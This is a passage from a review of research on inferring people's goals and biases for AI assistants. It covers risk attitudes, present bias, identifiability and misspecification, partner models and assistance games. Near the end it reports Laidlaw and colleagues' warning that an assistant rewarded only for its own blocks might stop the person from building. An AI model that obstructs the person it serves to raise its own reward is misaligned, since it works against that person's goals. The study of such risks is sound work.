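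In Kwon and colleagues' first study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a late fee. Most people chose to stop when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, and most also chose to stop when the chance was 5%, although accelerating was then better on average. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so attitudes to risk seem to matter most in close decisions. The two models were equally accurate for the 95% light, but prospect theory was much more accurate for the 5% one. However, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy on the same choices they had used to fit the models, which favours the model with more parameters.

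The cup experiment is a better test, because the robot had to act on its predictions. After some practice, ten people built one tower with a robot that used the Boltzmann model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They built the stable tower 75% of the time. The Boltzmann robot predicted the risky tower and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the prospect theory robot, people finished sooner and rated the work as more efficient, and the arm travelled a shorter distance. But a robot programmed only with the fact that most people build the stable tower would have done just as well. Prospect theory should have an advantage when the points or the odds change, because it can make a new prediction without new data.

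The robot also didn't estimate each person's attitude to risk. An agent in Smith and Zhang (2025), *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, adapted to simulated partners whose attitudes to risk it didn't know at the start, and it coordinated better with them than an agent that assumed a rational partner.

A person's attitude to risk can also distort what an assistant learns about their wishes. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated people compared ways a robot might move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. If someone exaggerates rare dangers, a method that ignores this may overestimate how much they mind a collision. A method that also fitted the parameters of prospect theory made better decisions than the simpler method with such users, but worse ones with users who weighed risks normally, probably because the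 extra parameters needed more data.

With real people, those parameters can be hard to estimate. For *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to hold a handle that a robot would either move to a target or drag sideways. People knew the probability of the sideways pull, which ranged from 10% to 90%, and could brace against it in advance. Five of them braced almost every time, whatever the probability, and the others braced more often as it rose. Prospect theory fitted these choices about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical model that assumes nothing about psychology. Two of prospect theory's parameters also changed considerably when the fitting started from different values. Some of the five who almost always braced said they trusted themselves more than the robot, or didn't mind the effort. Both reasons would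 influence a parameter meant to measure attitude to risk, even though neither is such an attitude.

Prospect theory combines mistakes with preferences, so even a good fit doesn't show which of the two explains a person's choice. Someone who stops at the yellow light may overestimate a 5% chance, in which case learning the true figure could change their mind. Or they may know the figure and hate the thought of a $500 ticket, in which case there is no mistake to correct. An assistant that gives advice would have to distinguish these cases, unlike the robot in Kwon and colleagues' cup task, which only had to fit in with the person's choice.

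### Temptation

People can also be wrong about their own future choices. Present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight, often leads to this. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model it by dividing a reward by a number that grows with the delay:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

The parameter k sets how strong the bias is. At k = 1, with delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $3.44 today and the second $3.23. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

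A *naive* planner doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a *sophisticated* one does. In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice is naive and is choosing between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop on the shortest route to it. Suppose a doughnut gives her 8 units of pleasure on arrival and 6 units of regret one step later, while the café gives her 2 units of pleasure on arrival and 4 more one step later. The café is better overall, with a total of 6 units against 2. Alice starts three steps from the shop and five from the café. With k = 1, she values the café at 0.90 and the doughnut at 0.80 from there, so she sets off for the café by the shortest route. At the shop door, she values the doughnut at 5 and the café at 1.67, so she goes into the shop. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows what would happen at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

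Alice's walk is puzzling if she wanted a doughnut all along, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare combinations of preferences, beliefs, k, type of planner and random error. If Alice knows what is open and both branches are equally good, the likely explanations are that she made many random errors or that she is a naive planner who likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop. If she liked the café much more, she wouldn't have given in to the doughnut.

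Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation for routes like these. Another 71 people, who lacked that background, more often suggested that the walker was mistaken about what was open or preferred one shop. The model also ranked these explanations above present bias. An assistant would therefore need to know someone's habits to tell temptation from ignorance.

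In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same walker. Two ended at the doughnut shop, and one took the long way round to the café. Under a model without present bias, these trips imply that the walker prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. Of the participants, 54% chose the café as the walker's preference, which is not a clear majority given the margin of error of seven percentage points.

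These participants all judged a fictional walker. Nobody estimated k for a real person or used it to help anyone. Such help would need some care, since an assistant that steered this walker away from doughnuts would be overruling two of the walker's three choices because of a 59% probability. It could instead point out the long route and leave the choice to the walker.

Of these four kinds of parameter, only beliefs about controls and attitudes to risk have guided an assistant that worked with real people.

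| Parameter | Behaviour that reveals it | Help it suggests | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate (θ) | Going back to check something already seen | A reminder just before the decision, or advice if forgetting is severe | No, only with simulated users |
| Beliefs about how a system responds | Repeated errors in the same direction, such as descending too fast | Translating commands into ones that do what the person expects | Yes, with 12 players, using pooled data |
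| Attitude to risk (α, λ, γ) | Choosing a safe option that is worth less on average | Planning around the safe choice, or giving the true odds | Yes, in surveys of 30 and 50 people and with a robot arm and 10 people |
| Present bias (k) | Setting out for one thing and settling for something nearer | Suggesting a route or schedule that avoids the temptation | Only as judges of a fictional person |

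## How far the inferred parameters can be trusted

An assistant estimates a person's rate of forgetting or attitude to risk by finding the value that best explains what the person did. Sometimes several values explain it equally well, in which case the parameter is not *identifiable*. The model can also be *misspecified*. If it leaves out the real cause of the behavior, even the best-fitting value is misleading.

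### One percentage, many explanations

Suppose a person chooses option A over option B 73% of the time. With two options, the Boltzmann model is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much more the person values A than B. A gap of 1 unit with β = 1 gives 73%. So does a gap of 2 units with β = 0.5, because only the product matters. The person may have a mild preference and choose fairly reliably, or care twice as much and choose more carelessly.

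More choices of the same kind don't help the assistant separate β from the size of the gaps. If it also watches the person choose between C and D, it can double every gap, halve β and predict the same behaviour. It might learn that the gap between C and D is three times the gap between A and B, but not the size of either.

Adding a reward of known value does help reveal how much more the person values one option than another. Suppose the person now gets 1 extra unit for choosing B. If A was originally worth 1 unit more than B, the options are now equally good and the person will choose A half the time. If A was worth 2 units more, it is still ahead by 1 unit, and at β = 0.5 the person will choose it 62% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues relied on the same principle when they gave people a known goal to measure β.

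An assumption can sometimes take the place of extra data. If the same person chooses A only 62% of the time when tired, and the assistant assumes that tiredness doesn't change what they want, it can infer that β has halved, but not what β was originally.

The ambiguity is harmless if the assistant only has to pick the option the person prefers, which is A either way, but it matters when the assistant has to weigh that preference against something else. If getting A means a delay that leaves the person 1.5 units worse off, A is worth waiting for when the gap is 2 but not when it is 1.

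### The same behaviour, opposite wishes

The assistant in this example can at least infer that the person prefers A, but only because the Boltzmann model assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what behaviour can reveal without such an assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The *planner*, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skills and biases. An assistant can observe only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They make the generous assumption that the assistant knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

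Even then, R could be anything. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Three extreme explanations fit every possible policy:

- The person is perfectly rational, and their reward function gives them 1 point for each thing they actually do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. Their reward function takes away 1 point for each thing they actually do, and they always choose the worst action.
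- The person has no preferences and simply follows π.

In the search for the phone, most people would accept the explanation that the searcher wants the phone and has forgotten the call in the kitchen. Under the first extreme explanation, the searcher wanted to lift the sofa cushions for its own sake, so there was no mistake to correct. Under the third, nothing the assistant does matters to the searcher.

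The opposite of the sensible explanation also fits the searcher's behavior. A reversed planner, −p, treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Pairing it with −R therefore gives the same policy, −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Under this explanation, the searcher wants the phone to stay lost but is so bad at planning for this that they look for it. Both explanations predict the same next step, but an assistant should bring the phone if the first is true and hide it if the second is.

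Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the sensible explanation has to specify what the person wants and how their memory and biases interfere. Running that explanation's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three extreme explanations, so these can never be much more complex than the sensible one. The mirror image only adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is about as simple.

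Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. They also argue, as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the extreme ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong explanation over the sensible one.

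An assistant has to choose whether to serve R or −R, so the ambiguity between them matters in a way that it doesn't in physics. Someone could construct a contrived twin of any physical theory, but as one of the two researchers points out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction.

### What shared assumptions can settle

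People make such judgements all the time, and often agree. Nobody who saw the search would think that the searcher hoped to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a reasonable wish or a mistake. The theorem therefore shows only that an assistant has to start with some assumptions of this kind, not that inferring goals is hopeless.

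The weak assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones is enough to rule out the mirror image. The Boltzmann model includes this assumption, and every method of inferring goals described so far relies on something similar.

Shared assumptions help much less in deciding how much of someone's behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values, so an assistant can't reliably identify people's mistakes just by asking them.

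The people who judged Evans and colleagues' walker were almost evenly split over which shop the walker preferred. Shared assumptions are enough to establish that the searcher wants their phone. But if the searcher looks in the same coat three times, the reason could be forgetfulness, worry or thoroughness, and observers may well disagree about which.

Evidence about what a person is thinking might help identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win Bob's money and think she is ahead because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think she is behind because he is so confident.

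If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean. For a human Alice, an assistant could watch a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. If she then played to win, the obvious explanation would be that she wanted the money, though this again assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

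A less demanding approach is to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge, and *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) adds that the benefit over a Boltzmann model was very small. Shah's team attributed the small benefit to their neural network, which was more brittle than an exact planner. The experiment therefore does not show what better engineering could achieve, though better engineering would not remove the need for some assumption.

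### Which errors a model can tolerate

Every model of a person is wrong in some respects, so it matters which errors do harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an assistant that has unlimited data but is wrong about how the person makes decisions. They ask whether the reward function it infers would have the same best policies as the true one, and whether it would rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters if the assistant can't achieve the best result and has to choose between imperfect policies.

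If the assistant assumes that people are perfectly rational, any error in that assumption can make its inferences wrong. The Boltzmann model does much better. It correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. It ranks all the policies correctly only if nothing other than β is wrong. This is why the two explanations of the 73% lead to the same choice between A and B.

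People can make many random errors and still meet the condition of taking the best action most often, but many of the limitations described earlier can violate it. Someone with a small search budget or a fixed habit, like Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter, may usually take a worse action, so a Boltzmann model could infer the wrong preference however much data it had.

If the assistant is wrong about how the person expects actions to change the world, none of the standard models can guarantee that it will correctly identify the best policies. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander players may illustrate this problem. There is also no guarantee if the assistant is wrong about the *discount factor*, γ, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate found the effect of a wrong γ surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and can have difficulty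 determining it afterwards.

A wrong γ can do harm. Suppose the assistant assumes γ = 0.5, so a reward counts half as much if it comes one step later. Add two items to the person's reward function: a gain of 5 for entering the hall, and a loss of 10 for leaving it on the next step. At γ = 0.5 the later loss counts as 5, so the items cancel. (A loss of 5 for each extra step spent in the hall makes longer stays cancel too.) Under this model, the person would behave the same with or without these items, so the assistant might include them in its estimate. But if the true γ is 0.9, the loss counts as 9, and the items amount to a penalty of 4 for walking through the hall. An assistant that planned with this reward function and the correct γ could send the person on a pointless detour to avoid the hall.

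The discount factor γ is less of a problem when the person's wishes are simple. If the reward function assigns value to only one event, such as picking up the phone, γ does not affect which policies are best. This no longer holds if the person also wants to avoid waking a child on the way.

Skalse and Abate require the inferred best policies to match the true ones exactly. They expect a nearly correct γ to produce nearly correct policies, but leave that question to later work.

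### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a model of a person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, even an extremely small divergence can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

One of their examples can be pictured as a person setting a heater. The dial runs from 0 to 1, and w is the setting the person likes best. The assistant sees them turn the dial to 1 and infers that w is close to 1. But w is actually close to 0, and the person is irrationally drawn to a tiny range of settings at the top of the dial. Because the range is so narrow, the assumed policy is almost correct overall. The estimate of w is still far off, because the assistant's only observation falls inside that range.

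Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the points where an assistant happens to observe them. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under a precise version of this condition, called strong log-concavity, they prove that

average of (inferred w − true w)² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(person's policy ‖ assumed policy)

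The number c is larger when the data narrow w down more sharply to a single value. With c = 4 and an average divergence of 0.02, the average squared error in w is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

This is good news for anyone trying to improve a partner model, but the condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The proof also assumes that the data fit only one value of w, so it does not address the identifiability problem in the 73% example.

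The guarantee can also be very loose. For someone with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives an upper limit of about 167 on the error. By comparison, the divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that gives all five equal probability is only 1.6. So the formula shows that the possible error shrinks as the discount factors get closer, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

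The experiments are more reassuring. In simulated grids, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward, both for agents that underestimated the chance of slipping and for agents that gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander in which the landing pad could be off to one side. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.

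The researchers trained a network to copy these games and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the position of the landing pad using assumed models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the human copy. The closer the model was to the human copy, the more accurate the inference. This was a fairly easy test, because there was only one unknown number and each change to the assumed model brought it directly closer to the true policy. A designer who adds a new bias to a partner model can't be sure that the change will do the same.

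### Biases can be informative

Chan and colleagues found that a person's irrationality can help an assistant infer what they want, if the assistant models that irrationality correctly. They simulated people with various biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random problems. For every bias except one based on prospect theory, the assistant inferred the reward function more accurately at some strength of the bias than from perfectly rational behaviour.

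Someone who always chooses the better option will choose A whether it is slightly or vastly better than B, so their choices don't show how strong the preference is. Someone who makes occasional mistakes might choose A 73% of the time when it is slightly better and 99% of the time when it is vastly better, so an assistant that knows their β can work out the strength of the preference from how often they choose A.

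Short-sighted planning can reveal a person's preferences for a similar reason. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving simulations, drivers had one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the assistant gave the right set a probability of about 25%, little better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. These mistakes helped the assistant distinguish some of the sets, and the probability it gave the right one rose to about 50%.

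If an assistant uses the wrong model of how a person plans, watching that person can leave it with conclusions worse than its initial guess. This sometimes happened when the simulated people had a systematic bias and the assistant used a Boltzmann model. In one grid, a short-sighted person took a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for them to consider when planning. Using the Boltzmann model, the assistant inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

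An assistant that knew the type of a person's bias but not its strength often did better than one that used a Boltzmann model. This was true even when the assistant assumed that the person heavily discounted later rewards, but the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Recognizing that someone is short-sighted may therefore matter more than measuring exactly how short-sighted they are.

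The researchers chose the bias in each simulation, whereas an assistant would have to discover it. A wrong guess could do harm, as Tung and colleagues found with their risk model. Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because nobody can observe a real person's reward function. Researchers who ask people what they want, or infer it from their behaviour, have to make assumptions about the biases they are trying to study. Across the field, researchers can check a partner model's predictions against real behaviour, but they usually can't check its inferences about what people want unless they assign the goal themselves.

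### Structured models against learned ones

If explicit assumptions are so risky, a network that learns to predict people without them might be better. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. The structured model assumed that a driver wants to make progress, avoid collisions, stay in lane and drive smoothly, and it learned how much weight the driver gives to each. The other was a network that predicted the driver's actions directly.

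The robot car started behind the other driver and had to get past. When the structured model's assumptions were correct, it needed less data and earned the highest reward. It also performed better with drivers it had not trained on. A network that learned only from recorded driving never got past, but one that kept learning from its own encounters did almost as well as the structured model. When the simulated driver departed too far from the assumptions, the network outperformed the structured model if it had enough data.

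The researchers later realized that their task was a poor test of the seemingly sensible rule to use structure when data are scarce and a network when they are plentiful. Most of the wrong predictions were that the other driver would move out of the way, and these still led the robot to the right plan.

In a revised version of the paper, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) replaced the task with one in which the robot had to pull in ahead of another car. This worked only if the robot expected the other driver to make room. The structured model predicted this from the start because it assumed that drivers avoid collisions. The network did not, so the robot waited for the other car to pass and never gathered examples of drivers making room from which the network could learn. The network succeeded only when the researchers added examples from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed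 about ten times as much data as the structured model.

Swamy and colleagues then broke the structured model's assumptions in eight ways. Some simulated drivers had blind spots, some panicked when a car came close and some planned only one step ahead. The network matched the structured model in most cases but never outperformed it.

The structured model did better because it was wrong about one simulated driver, who was aggressive and tried to stay ahead of the robot. The model predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot pulled in front, which happened to earn more in the long run. The robot's planner looked only a short way ahead, and the wrong prediction made up for that weakness. An assistant can thus perform well with a model that is wrong about its partner, and good performance doesn't show that the inferred parameters are accurate. Swamy and colleagues expect networks to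 do better in general if they get enough of the right data. All the drivers were simulated, so neither version shows which approach works better with people.

Models trained on millions of examples of real behaviour are hard to outperform at prediction. Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a family of chess networks trained on human games from different rating ranges. Each network predicts the moves that players in its range would make, including their mistakes. A chess tutor could use Maia to find positions that its pupil is likely to misplay. But a rating summarizes results and doesn't show whether the pupil overlooks threats or stops searching too soon. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model separates these causes of error, at least in a simpler game.

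Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, extends this approach well beyond chess. *Not Even Wrong* points out that the same method could model data from any kind of behaviour, including non-human behaviour, so its success is not evidence for a particular mental mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who compare only outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that produces the same answers without thinking. It accuses Centaur's supporters of taking for granted functionalism, the view that a process is mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of.

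This criticism applies to structured models too. A different process might match people's choices as well as Jacob and colleagues' search budgets do, so other evidence helps, such as the eye movements van Opheusden and colleagues recorded.

### What readable parameters add

A readable parameter makes it easier to find out that a model is wrong. If an assistant's model of a person includes the belief "has forgotten the call in the kitchen", the assistant can mention the call. The person might reply that they remember it and are looking for their keys. The assistant can then correct its estimates of their memory and goal, and keep everything else it has learned about them. Centaur can't be corrected in this way because its parameters aren't readable.

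Designers can also inspect the model's assumptions before anyone uses the assistant, such as whether people value smooth driving, or whether they forget things but never misremember them. In a neural network, the equivalent assumptions are spread across the weights and the training data.

A parameter can be readable, fit the data well and still describe the wrong cause. Zhu and colleagues recovered the rate of forgetting accurately in their simulated maze, where all the users behaved as their memory model assumes. Real people may turn back for reasons other than forgetting. In the earlier example, a person sees the ball and then has two chances to forget it. With a forgetting rate of 0.7, the model predicts that they will turn back on 73% of trips. Someone with a perfect memory who turns back that often because they like to be certain would fit this prediction exactly. The assistant would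 report a forgetting rate of 0.7, and more trips of the same length would only make it more confident.

The assistant could detect the error by comparing trips of different lengths. If forgetting is the cause, the person should turn back about 58% of the time on a trip with one chance to forget and 79% of the time on a trip with four. Someone who likes to check would turn back 73% of the time on both trips. The assistant could also try a reminder, which should prevent most of the forgetful person's detours but might make no difference to someone who likes to check.

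## Choosing how to help when the goal is uncertain

To be useful, an assistant has to choose how to help while it is still unsure what the person wants. By the time it has worked out whether someone is forgetful or just likes to check, that person may already have walked back to the room and returned.

Researchers describe this problem as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers a version in which the assistant doesn't know the person's goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends this to reward functions in general.

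At the start of the game, chance picks a situation and a goal. Both players know how likely each goal was, but only the person sees which one came up. Both then see everything that happens, including each other's actions, and after each step they receive the same reward. The score for a pair of policies is their joint expected return:

J(π_H, π_A) = average of Σ γ^(t−1) × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; goal)

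The sum runs over the steps t of a game, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over all possible goals and chance events. The person's policy π_H can depend on the goal, but the assistant's policy π_A can depend only on what has happened so far.

The assistant therefore tries to increase the person's reward without adopting the person's wishes as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. If the robot copied the reward function it inferred, it would try to get coffee for itself, but in an assistance game it tries to get coffee for the person. It also gets no reward for guessing the goal correctly, so learning about the goal is useful only if it leads to better help.

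### Fixing the partner model

Finding two good policies at once is hard when each depends on the other, so researchers usually simplify the problem by using a fixed partner model. The person's next action is then a chance event whose probabilities depend on the situation and the goal. That leaves one decision-maker, the assistant, and one hidden fact, the goal. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard type of planning problem. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues credit this result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. Fern and colleagues had made the same simplification from the start, treating the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the person as a second decision-maker, who may act partly to inform the assistant.

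After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by inverse planning, but now it also has to plan its own actions. The best plan depends on π_H, which determines both what the assistant learns from each of the person's actions and what it expects the person to do next.

Suppose someone building a wall leaves a gap, and 30% of houses have a window at that spot. A builder who wants a window there always leaves a gap. Among builders who want a solid wall, a methodical one leaves a gap there 5% of the time, and a haphazard one, who places blocks in any order, does so 50% of the time. Given the gap, the probability of a window is 90% with the methodical builder and 46% with the haphazard one. If a correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, the assistant should leave the methodical builder's gap alone. Filling the haphazard builder's gap is slightly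 better on average than doing nothing, but if the model predicts that the builder is about to fill it, the assistant should work elsewhere. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an assistant learns from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

An assistant can help without knowing a person's goals and biases in advance. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats the person's biases as unknown parameters, alongside those that describe what the person wants. The assistant plans under uncertainty about both and gives advice that the person is free to ignore. Zhu and colleagues' assistant for forgetful users works similarly. Someone still has to decide which biases are possible.

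### How hard the planning problem is

Fern and colleagues proved that even with a fixed partner model, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any assistant policy can reach a given score. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for them. But the proof uses an unusual person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Most people reveal their goals much earlier, so simple methods may still work.

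One method applies when the assistant has a helpful action for each action the person might take, such as opening the door they are about to use. Fern and colleagues assume that the person is competent, always accepts useful help and loses nothing if the assistant opens the wrong door. The assistant tracks which goals are still possible and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighting each goal by its initial probability.

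Each time the person turns down an offer, the total probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half. The goals that remain must fit what the person did and not what the assistant offered. They can't have had more probability than the goals that fit the offer, or the assistant would have made a different offer, so they have at most half of the total. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most 10 wrong offers before only one folder is left.

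Fern and colleagues extended this method to messier problems. Their assistants substantially reduced people's work in two game-like environments.

### One likely goal or all of them

Many assistants wait until one goal is clearly the most probable, and then help with that goal alone. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach *predict-then-act* and tests it on a task where the user steers a fork-holding robot arm with a joystick towards one of several bites of food on a plate. The bites are close together, so the user's choice often becomes clear only near the end. On average, the predict-then-act assistant took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

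Javdani and colleagues' own assistant uses its whole belief from the start. It chooses

the action a that minimizes Σ P(goal) × C(a, goal)

C is the total cost of reaching a goal if the assistant takes action a now and then helps as well as it can. In the feeding task, the assistant begins by turning the fork to the right angle and moving it towards the plate, which helps with every bite. Users said this early help was the most useful because positioning the fork was the slowest part of the task.

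With this assistant, people reached their goals faster and used the joystick less than with predict-then-act, in both the feeding task and a simpler task of grasping objects. They preferred it in the feeding task but had no clear preference in the grasping task. In a third task, people wrapped gifts while a robot stamped other boxes. With this assistant, they spent less time waiting and collided with the robot less often, but the results for total time were mixed. Once the predict-then-act robot was confident of the person's goal, it could use better software to plan its movements, which made it faster.

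Sometimes no action helps with all the likely goals. If the robot's hand is exactly between two objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other. If the hand is further back, it can get closer to both by moving forward.

Considering every goal also helps an assistant avoid doing harm. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of helping someone collect a gem in a maze with locked doors. The first chooses the plan with the best average result over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The second picks one goal at random according to its probability and follows the best plan for it. Suppose the person has a 55% chance of wanting the red gem and a 45% chance of wanting the blue one. Using the only key on the nearest door gets the red gem in 5 steps but puts the blue one out of reach, which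 counts as 100 steps. A longer route gets either gem in 8 steps. The average is about 48 steps for the nearest door and 8 for the longer route, so the first method takes the longer route. The second method uses the key on the nearest door 55% of the time.

Averaging can't correct inaccurate inferences about the goal, though. In the one problem of this kind where the inferences were inaccurate, the averaging method failed, while the random method sometimes helped with the right goal by chance.

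Both C and the average also assign no value to actions that would reveal the goal, because the formula treats the goal as if it will be known after the next step. This works well when the person's own movements soon reveal the goal, but an assistant that uses only this formula will never have a reason to ask a question.

If an assistant will get no more evidence about the goal, averaging over the possible goals is optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that watches a person first and then works alone. In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at w, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − w. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers that w is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75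 on average, and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the robot makes staples. If the person makes one of each, the average is 1/2, so 90 of one kind are worth 45 and the robot makes 50 of each.

Almost any house needs a foundation, so an assistant helping to build one can start digging before it knows much about the design. Suppose each correct action earns one point and each incorrect action loses one. If 95% of the likely houses need a particular block of earth removed, removing it is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points on average. Decorations differ more from house to house. If the most likely decorative block above the door has a 20% chance of being right, placing it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. An assistant that acted only on the most likely house would do both jobs, while one that considered the whole distribution would dig now and leave the decoration until it knew more.

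### A house with too many possible designs

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game around this task in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the person sees the design of the house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both the person and the assistant can move around, place blocks and break them. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the number of blocks that still need placing or breaking to match the design.

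The designs come from houses that people had built in an earlier study. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine types of block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, too many for any assistant to list, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Fern and colleagues' halving argument would not help much, because if all the designs were equally likely, it would allow more than 1,300 wrong offers, and a wrong block has to be removed.

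The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It could easily learn to build a house when it knew the design. When the design was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing, and after training it built 0.0% of the house on average. Early in training, an assistant acts more or less at random and most of the blocks it places or breaks are wrong, so it learns most clearly that building loses points. The score also rises and falls with the person's actions, which makes it hard to tell what the assistant contributed, and even a sensible guess about the design is sometimes wrong.

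Laidlaw and colleagues then adjusted the training, and the best version built 7.2% of the house. One of the adjustments was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

### Searching without knowing the goal

PPO has to learn what the person wants and how to help from the same noisy score. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, learns the two separately. It is based on AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, the same kind of search that Jacob and colleagues used to model chess players.

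To search ahead in chess, a program only needs the rules, which determine the result of every move. An assistant can't calculate the results of its actions in this way, because the next situation depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden design. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict both. The network has a memory of the game so far, and four outputs, or *heads*:

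- The policy head suggests which actions the assistant should consider.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house.
- The human action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

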